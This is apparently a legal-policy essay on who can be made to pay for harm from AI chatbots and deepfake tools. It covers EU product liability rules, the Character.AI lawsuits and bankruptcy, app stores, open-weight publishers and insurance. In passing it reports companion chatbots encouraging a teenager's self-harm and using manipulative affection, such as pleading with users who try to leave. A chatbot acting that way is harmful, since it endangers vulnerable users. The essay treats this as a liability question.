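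In the first days of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission had also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

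Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok on X, but the new ban also covers small websites that only digitally undress people, which are not subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

These rules are mainly for regulators to enforce, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, so it came too late for the people Grok depicted in January. A chatbot released earlier may still be covered if the company later changes it substantially, for example through a major update.

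The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, an issue that American courts are deciding state by state. But the directive's preamble excludes information. In a 2021 case under the previous directive, a reader was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that bad advice from its model is likewise excluded as information. The injured person would reply that the newspaper merely carried the advice, while the chatbot is software that generated it. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

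A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

Two of the directive's rules make this easier to prove. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to harm herself, and her parents have the transcript. Under the first rule, if the transcript is enough to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests of long conversations. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but a company can't withhold evidence simply by calling it a trade secret.

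If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the chatbot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the parents establish a defect and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury.

The company might instead disclose everything and leave the family with thousands of pages it can't interpret. If technical or scientific complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with records showing that the girl was injured before she downloaded the app.

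The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so an invasion of privacy doesn't count by itself. The South Carolina woman in the American class action, who lost five hours of work over a fake bikini picture, would have no claim unless she had also suffered a recognized psychological injury. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away an "uncensored" model probably isn't liable under it.

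Britain isn't bound by the directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the older European rules, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that comes without a physical product.

### What victims must prove in Europe and the United States

| Issue | Revised EU directive | American product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Yes, though information is not | Depends on the state; largely unsettled |
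| What makes it defective? | Less safety than people may expect or the law requires | Often a feasible safer design; in some states, consumer expectations |
| How does the claimant get the company's evidence? | By presenting a plausible claim | Usually through discovery, after surviving a motion to dismiss |
| Who proves causation? | The claimant, but courts must sometimes presume it | The claimant |
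| What if a user's crime contributed? | The company's liability is not reduced | The crime may break the causal chain, especially if it was unforeseeable |

The last row is relevant to the argument that only the user is to blame. Under the directive, the maker of a defective image tool can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming the user who misused it, though it can try to recover the money from that user. The victim must still prove that the tool was defective, and if a determined user defeated strong safeguards, that would be good evidence that it wasn't. A court can reduce the award if the victim was partly at fault. The directive also bars companies from limiting this liability in their terms of service.

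European claimants' main advantage over American ones is the set of presumptions, which may let a family win even if it can't explain how a model works. The disclosure rule helps less, because American discovery is usually broader, and a family whose claim survives a motion to dismiss can question executives under oath. An American company can raise the First Amendment against the whole claim, while a European one would have to argue that liability was a disproportionate restriction on expression.

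### Whether these rules restrict lawful adult use

Critics object that rules aimed at other people also restrict adults. Italy's order was about children, but adults lost erotic conversations with Replika too. Griffiths mentions services that avoid Ofcom's action by blocking British users or shutting down their sites, which leaves British adults without those services. Adults who keep access may have to prove their age. Ofcom says that blocking a site could affect freedom of expression and that it does not expect to do so routinely.

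Defenders of the rules can reply that they don't restrict most adult fiction. The nudification ban doesn't apply to imaginary adults, or to real ones who have explicitly agreed. Britain requires age checks for pornography but lets adults watch it. Luka could have offered erotic role play to Italian adults if it had handled their data lawfully and kept children out.

That is a good answer for images of real people, where the person in the picture has the stronger claim, but it is less satisfying for companion chatbots. A company can't easily tell which affectionate messages a regulator would consider manipulative, and because fines can reach 7 percent of turnover, it may remove the affection for everyone. The Commission could reduce that risk by specifying which techniques it means, such as pleading with users who try to leave. Companies could then drop those techniques and keep the rest for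 adults.

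## Which companies and people can be made to pay

A family that wins a product liability case in Europe or the United States still has to collect the money. The company behind the chatbot may not have it, so lawyers also look at who else built, financed or distributed the product.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her case settled before a court decided who was responsible for what, and Character Technologies later filed for bankruptcy. Courts have barely considered some of the other possible defendants:

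| Who | Main legal route | How far chatbot cases have got | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or operator | Negligence, product liability, consumer protection | Claims have survived motions to dismiss | The company may run out of money |
| Technology supplier or cloud partner | Defective component; aiding and abetting | Both survived a motion to dismiss in *Garcia* | Proving involvement and knowledge |
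| Founder | Personal wrongdoing | Judge put off deciding whether she could hear the claims | Suing in the right state |
| Investor | Very little, if it only supplied money | No ruling reported | Limited liability |
| Licensee | Responsibility for its own chatbot | No ruling reported | Not liable for the seller's past |
| Persona creator | Negligence or intentional wrongdoing | No lawsuit reported | Often anonymous, young or poor |
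| App store | Responsibility as a seller | No ruling reported | Section 230 |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | Defective component or design | Claims against Stability AI undecided | No control after release |

The operator is usually the easiest to sue because it chose the advertising, the age checks and often the persona. If a small companion app rents its model from another developer, that developer is a supplier, like a company that makes brakes for someone else's cars.

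### Google as a supplier

Garcia alleged that Google's involvement began long before it paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology in August 2024. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In 2023 Google began supplying Character.AI with computing power in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

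In a May 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a component's supplier has to pay if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Collaboration alone may not be enough. Conway cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, but that court found that the company had not substantially participated in building them into the cars.

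Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that Character.AI's app could not have existed without Google's specialized chips. Conway ruled that these allegations were enough for the claim against Google as a supplier to continue. Google would not have been a supplier if Character.AI had only used similar technology that Google had made public.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. That claim requires showing that Google gave substantial help and actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of LaMDA. Conway contrasted Google's help with Twitter's in a 2023 Supreme Court case, because the Islamic State had used Twitter like any other member of the public, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to one customer's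 needs.

Google said that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed the app "or any component part of it", according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. Law professor Eric Goldman pointed out on his blog that Judge Conway could not yet consider evidence of what either company had done to fix the problems after 2021. He is right that this could have changed the result. Worries about a research model are fairly weak evidence that Google knew, two years later, that a different company's app was defective.

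Conway's reasoning would rarely apply to a cloud company that rents standard servers to anyone who pays. It poses a greater risk to a developer that helps a companion app adapt a model after the developer's own staff have warned about that use.

### Founders, investors and licensees

Founders can be liable for wrongs they personally commit, but they don't normally owe their company's debts. Conway did not decide whether Shazeer and De Freitas had wronged Sewell, because they argued that a Florida court had no power over them.

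Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave the court no such power. She argued instead that the founders and the company were really the same. To show this, she would have had to prove that they completely dominated the company and used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that injured her. She alleged that they had written much of the model's code, set up the company to bypass Google's safety rules, and left "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google.

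Conway thought these allegations could conceivably be enough. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the harm as one that all four defendants had a legal duty to prevent, but Conway had not decided whether the founders had that duty. A family could avoid the argument over jurisdiction by suing founders in their home state. Kentucky has also sued both men.

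Investors normally risk only the money they put in. The claims against Google survived because of its alleged technical help, not its investment. An investor who personally ordered staff to remove a safeguard would be easier to sue than one who only invested money.

A licensee that builds its own chatbot is responsible for that chatbot, but a license doesn't normally make it pay for harm the seller caused earlier. A company also doesn't become liable for what the seller's staff did in their old jobs merely by hiring them. This applies to Disney and Google, which both have plenty of money. Karandeep Anand, formerly Character.AI's chief executive, became Disney's chief technology officer in September 2026, and Character.AI's founders are back at Google.

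### People who write their own companions

A persona creator can't rely on Section 230 for a character description, because the creator wrote it. Still, someone who invents a villain that mocks everybody has probably done nothing unlawful. The case would be much stronger against someone who wrote a character to torment a particular classmate and knew that she was suicidal. Even if that claim succeeded, a teenage creator might have no money to pay damages.

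Sometimes the creator and the user are the same person. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied companions that can keep memories, wake themselves on a timer and message a user who has gone quiet. They read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four designed for companionship and four as assistants. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and six had never programmed before.

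The companions and assistants used much the same mechanisms for different purposes. An assistant might start running again to continue a task, while a companion might write a diary about its afternoon alone and then message the user because of their relationship. Some projects had code that could stop the companion from acting after a user had said no, while others relied only on a written instruction to the model.

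The women understood how their companions worked but still felt that the companions made choices of their own. For example, they knew they had set the timer but saw what the companion did when it woke as its own decision. The study didn't cover who should pay for harm, and ten enthusiasts can't represent companion users in general. But the study shows that even someone who built a chatbot may see its behavior as the chatbot's own doing.

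A chatbot can't pay damages, so a court has to look for a person or company behind its behavior. Feng and colleagues argue that accountability should depend on what a companion chatbot remembers, what it initiates and what it claims about itself, and on whether users can inspect, change and enforce those settings. This argument could help in a design defect case where a company relied on a written instruction to stop its chatbot from pestering people, because the claimant could point to a limit in the code as a feasible safer design. A user who wrote the instruction herself, using free software, may have nobody else to sue.

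### App stores and open-weight publishers

Apple and Google distribute companion apps and often take a share of what users pay. An injured user could argue that an app store is a seller and therefore liable for a defective product. American courts disagree about whether online marketplaces count as sellers even for physical goods. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery sold by another company on its site, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled the following year that Amazon was not the seller of other companies' goods.

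Section 230 is a better defense for an app store than for a chatbot company, because somebody else supplied the app. But it may not cover everything a store does. In 2025 a federal judge in California let users pursue claims against Apple and Google for processing payments in casino-style apps, because he didn't consider that publishing. A companion app's customers might make the same argument about subscription payments, though a court could find that taking a payment didn't cause the injury.

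The publisher of an open-weight model supplies a component to people it may never meet. Under the test Conway applied, a claimant would struggle to show that the publisher took part in building a particular companion, and would instead have to argue that the model was defective when it was released. If someone else had since retrained the model to refuse less, the publisher could blame that change. Whoever retrained it would have a weaker defense. They could say that the label "uncensored" was warning enough, but that argument fails against a third-party victim, who never saw the label.

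Commercial services also use open-weight models. To save money, Character Technologies began adapting other developers' open-weight models instead of building its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If a family complains about a recent conversation, the chatbot's words might therefore have come partly from a model published by a company the family had never heard of.

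### How the Character.AI cases ended

In January 2026, Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The cases were dismissed in October. The settlements included no admission of liability, and no court had found the company, its founders or Google responsible for a death.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The company said high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure to bring in enough cash.

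Its finances would have been bad even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny repeats figures that 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The lawsuits probably made things worse, but we can't tell by how much.

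Disney's $20 million offer for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology set the opening price for an auction. The offer did not include users' chats. Another company, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million for the platform itself, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

The auction raised the price of the platform. Smirks and Pangs won it for more than $32 million, and Disney won its license for $20 million, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court still had to approve both deals at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

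### What happens to unpaid claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a consumer protection case, so Kentucky could still win a ruling, but it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, someone harmed by a chatbot in 2025 would generally have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale, not from the buyer. The buyer would still be responsible for harm it causes after taking over.

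When a company goes bankrupt, injured people are usually among the last creditors paid. Suppose a bankrupt chatbot company sells everything for $45 million. Secured lenders, bankruptcy lawyers and other creditors with priority take $20 million, which leaves $25 million for $100 million in ordinary claims. A family owed $4 million would receive $1 million, or 25 cents on the dollar. A family whose settlement was still unpaid when the company filed for bankruptcy would normally be paid at the same rate.

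The numbers in this paragraph are invented. Character Technologies reported more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, but the filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't explain how the company will treat lawsuits.

People who don't yet know they have a claim, such as parents who discover a transcript after the filing deadline, could lose the most. They might argue that nobody gave them proper notice. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted that argument from some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches, which the company had not disclosed before its 2009 bankruptcy.

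The bankruptcy doesn't automatically protect other defendants. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a bankruptcy plan generally can't release claims against anyone who is not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Families who have not settled could therefore still sue Google or the founders, but they would need separate evidence against each one.

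### What happens to users' chats

On October 14, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale of the platform had to address child safety and privacy. The following month, 42 of them objected to the proposed terms. The platform had more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

The states objected that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and pass the chats on to somebody else, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The chats include conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and the company had attached risk scores to users it flagged. The states wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions protecting users.

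They also distrusted the buyer, which was set up one day before the company chose its bid as the opening bid for the auction. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund.

The states quote a privacy policy with the line "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Bankruptcy law gives extra protection to customer data if the company's policy forbade transferring it. But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) links to an analysis arguing that Character.AI's policy did not forbid such transfers. A policy can rule out everyday sales of data and still allow a transfer when the whole business changes owners. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies said the court would need a privacy ombudsman before any sale of customer data.

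After the auction, the company announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This meets one of the states' main demands, but a child who gave a false birthdate may be recorded as an adult. The company also denied that it was selling to a data broker, since the buyer planned to keep the service running. It didn't explain what would happen to the minors' chats. Deleting them would protect children's privacy but could also destroy evidence that a family needs.

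### Insurance and indemnities

Liability insurance can pay a victim even when the company can't. A standard business policy covers accidental injuries, and the insurer remains responsible if the company goes bankrupt. But the policy may not cover injuries from a chatbot. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add at renewal to exclude harm arising from generative AI.

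Insurance policies also commonly exclude harm the policyholder intended, and California law forbids insurers to cover willful acts. So the more convincingly a family argues that a company deliberately hurt children to make money, the easier it becomes for the insurer to refuse to pay. The family may recover more money by claiming ordinary carelessness, even though that sounds less damning.

Companies also shift costs with indemnities, like the one in xAI's terms. A developer may require each company that runs an app on its model to cover the developer's costs if an injured user sues. This gives the app company a reason to be careful, but the promise is worth nothing if that company has no money. Large AI companies offer indemnities to their business customers, mostly for copyright claims rather than personal injuries. Founders often have an indemnity from their own company, but it loses much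 of its value when the company goes bankrupt.

### Operators with little to lose

A small operator that can't pay for all the harm it may cause has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell described this "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

Imagine a companion app with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million injury. A $20,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the company can lose only its $100,000, which makes its own expected loss just $1,000. Requiring insurance changes this only if the cover is large enough:

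| Invented rule | Expected yearly cost of skipping the safeguard | Does the $20,000 safeguard save the company money? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance required | $1,000 | No |
| $1 million of cover | About $11,000 | No |
| $10 million of cover | About $100,000 | Yes |

The table assumes that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay and drops the charge if the company buys the safeguard. Real insurers would struggle to do this because they have few past claims to learn from and may not be able to tell a good crisis protocol from a bad one. One faulty model could also injure customers of hundreds of apps at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently.

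Compulsory insurance would also give insurers power over what role play adults can have with chatbots. The cheapest way for a company to qualify for cover might be to refuse all dark or sexual role play, including the harmless kind. Small companies would find it hardest to afford the premiums, so the requirement could leave the market to a few large ones. Supporters can reply that drivers must have insurance even if they are poor. That is a good argument for requiring insurance from an app that charges lonely people $20 a month, but a much weaker one for requiring it from a hobbyist who shares a character with friends.

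The alternative is to make the model's developer pay when the app's operator can't. A large developer usually has money, and if it hosts the model it can set conditions and cut off an app that ignores them. Liability would give it a reason to do both. The main objection is that the developer may not know what an app is doing, and might respond to liability by refusing to serve any companion app.

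Supplier liability is easiest to justify when the model's developer hosts the model, earns money from the app and has been warned about the app. Without a warning, the developer may have had no good reason to suspect that one app among thousands was dangerous.

Holding the publisher liable is much harder to justify when a model's weights are open, because the publisher has no control over the model after release. If publishers had to pay for every misuse, many would stop releasing models, and people who use them for research or lawful fiction would lose access. A narrower rule could make publishers liable only for dangers they should have found and fixed before release.

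Neither remedy does much for someone whose abuser runs a free model at home. The abuser is liable but may have no money, and nobody can make him insure software they don't know he has. A fund financed by a levy on AI companies could compensate such victims. But careful companies would pay for harm they did nothing to cause, and a flat levy wouldn't reward anyone for building a safer model.
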